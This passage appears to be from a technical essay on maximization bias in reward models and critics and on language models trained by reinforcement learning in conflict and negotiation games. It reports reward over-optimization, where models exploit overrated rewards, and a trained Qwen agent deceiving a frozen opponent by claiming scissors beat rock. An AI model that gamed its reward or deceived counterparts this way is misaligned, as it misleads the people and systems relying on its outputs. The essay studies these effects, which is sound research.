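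Reward over-optimization occurs when a model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so its measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Shan and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each reasoning step, as highly susceptible to this kind of exploitation. They contrast these models with value estimates, which serve only as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged on average.

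Beechey and colleagues used a language model to judge whether their phone agent had completed its task. On 296 recorded attempts from a benchmark, the judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time in English and 89% in Chinese. However, training could move the agent toward attempts that the judge gets wrong, so the judge's accuracy might fall over time.

Best-of-n selection reintroduces a maximum without any Q-learning. The model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one a scorer rates highest. Suppose 16 answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds normal errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner scores 2.5 above the mean, with half of that gap due to higher quality and half to scoring error.

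If scoring errors are larger for one kind of reply, selecting the highest-scoring reply favors that kind. Suppose eight replies are aggressive and eight conciliatory, all equally good, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for the aggressive replies and 0.5 for the others. An aggressive reply gets the highest score about 97% of the time. If developers then train the model on the selected replies, it learns to be aggressive.

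A perfect checker avoids maximization bias. In the *Start Classifying* experiments, the ordinary PPO model got 15.9% of its attempts right but solved 38.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and a perfect checker would identify all of those solutions. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers would be much less useful, because on a problem the model never solves, it would accept at least one of 256 wrong answers 92% of the time.

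### Q-learning with a language model

Developers can also train a language model by Q-learning, with an estimated value for each possible next token or for each of several candidate replies. The target again takes a maximum, which for tokens covers far more actions than in any game discussed so far. With 150,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary size, the upper bound given earlier for independent normal errors is about 4.9 times their standard deviation. The errors of a real network are correlated, so the bias may be much smaller.

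Long answers make the compounding worse because language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so the excess is not discounted as it passes from token to token. An excess of 0.01 per token would add up to 5 over 500 tokens, although the true reward never exceeds 1. Bounding the estimates can prevent this, as in the classification critic, whose bins for math problems run from −0.1 to 1.1. The double and pessimistic estimators from earlier sections would also apply here, but not to GRPO, which has no learned values.

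### Why a critic's error is not the model's belief

A tabular Q-learner chooses actions using the values in its table, so overestimating the value of fighting can make it fight too often. Anyone can look up that estimate in the table. A language model trained with PPO has no such table. Its critic is a separate network that developers normally discard after training, so the critic's errors affect the finished model only through the changes they made to its policy. The model's behavior therefore might not reflect how accurate its critic was, and it could fight too often even if the critic valued fighting correctly.

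A language model may still contain information about how well it will do on a prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) trained simple linear predictors on a model's internal activations and on the uncertainty of the tokens it had produced. These predicted the model's average reward on a prompt about as well as a separately trained critic, and often better. The paper tested four models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B, on tasks including math, coding and tool use.

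These predictors come closer than the critic to measuring what the model expects. But they estimate the average reward for a whole prompt, not the value of fighting compared with yielding, and a readable signal might not affect the model's choices. To find out whether a language model overvalues aggression, researchers would have to compare the reward it predicts for each action with the reward that action earns.

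### Language models trained in conflict games

Several recent experiments train language models on games in which the players' interests conflict. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a form of GRPO in which a model plays against itself and each copy maximizes its own reward. They ran groups of games with the same random events and compared each game's return with the average of the others, rather than using a learned critic.

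The experiments used three games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that models would not recognize it. In the other two, players propose how to split items that may be worth 1 or 10 to each of them. One of these, Trust-and-Split, uses coins and lets the players exchange messages first. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began with higher rewards than greedy players get and then drifted toward defecting. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly what the coins were worth to them, and then each proposed to take all the coins.

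Two greedy players in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.5 points each per round. Agents trained with the sum of both players' points as their reward averaged 49.9, close to the maximum. But they earned only 17.5 when they played against greedy agents, who earned 50.6.

Agents could learn to be greedy in these games without overestimating action values. In a single round, being greedy earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, so an agent with perfectly accurate values would also learn to be greedy if it treated the other player's behavior as fixed. The hawk-dove game is different because yielding is the better response to an opponent who fights.

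The researchers' remedy, Advantage Alignment, also changes the advantage, adding a term that multiplies the other player's advantage by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. The term reinforces actions that help the other player if recent rounds went well for the agent, and actions that hurt the other player if they went badly. The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy opponents. A new agent trained against them learned to cooperate. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

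Greedy training also produced deception. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit that model after about 50 steps. The Qwen agent sometimes did this by claiming that scissors beat rock, and that the coins were therefore worth more to itself.

Price negotiation is closer to the hawk-dove game, since a tough offer gains more if the other side gives in but leaves both sides without a deal if it doesn't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against a seller that did not learn. The buyer's reward was the share of the possible savings it captured, 0 if there was no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

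The buyer bargained more aggressively over the first 12 training iterations, sharply lowering its opening offers. Between iterations 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its offers somewhat, and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30 on, it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still succeeded, which the researchers attribute to better persuasion.

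GRPO, the method described, has no critic, so critic error can't explain the deadlock. Sampling may have contributed. If seven of eight negotiations in a group deadlock and one earns 0.9, the mean reward is about 0.11, and the successful tough bargain gets a large positive advantage. The group may contain no moderate offers to compare it with.

Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it had not met in training, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of its deals, compared with 91.4% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. It still earned a higher average reward, 0.408 compared with GPT-5.4's 0.182, so its aggressiveness wasn't a mistake by the reward it was trained on.

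The optimal level of aggression depends on the penalty for a failed deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also uses GRPO, with groups of eight, and its outcome reward is likewise the share of the surplus, or 0 without a deal. If the chance that the other side accepts falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the agent's demanded share rises from 0 to 1, then with no penalty for failure the best demand is half the surplus, and half of all negotiations fail. With a penalty of 0.5, the best demand is a quarter of the surplus, and only a quarter of negotiations fail. An agent with accurate values would therefore become much less aggressive once this penalty was added.

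Tougher bargaining doesn't always lead to more failed negotiations. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small language models trained by PPO conceded more selectively. In the game Deal-or-No-Deal, they failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only to imitate examples. PPO uses a critic, but the comparison is between two stages of training, so it can't separate the critic's effect from the reward's.

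*GIFT* (2026) trains models toward equilibrium play on a set of matrix games that includes the stag hunt and Chicken, which is another name for the hawk-dove game. Training randomly keeps or reverses the signs of the payoffs and shifts them up or down by 100. The shift doesn't change which action is better, but reversing the signs does. With the payoffs used here, a mutual fight would then earn each side 3, and fighting would become the right reply to a fighter. The model therefore has to read the payoffs rather than rely on a habit of yielding. But equilibrium play is a poor test of overvaluation, because always fighting can be equilibrium play in Chicken.

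No published experiment appears to isolate value error from reward design, prompts and pretraining in language models that play such games. Piche and colleagues isolated reward design by changing whose points counted and keeping the algorithm the same. They also tried prompting an untrained model to reciprocate, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games. Their closest test of value estimates was removing the group baseline from Advantage Alignment, which lowered the average reward in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0 and stalled learning near the starting policy. They attribute this to noisier advantages. The test did not make the estimates systematically too high or too low.
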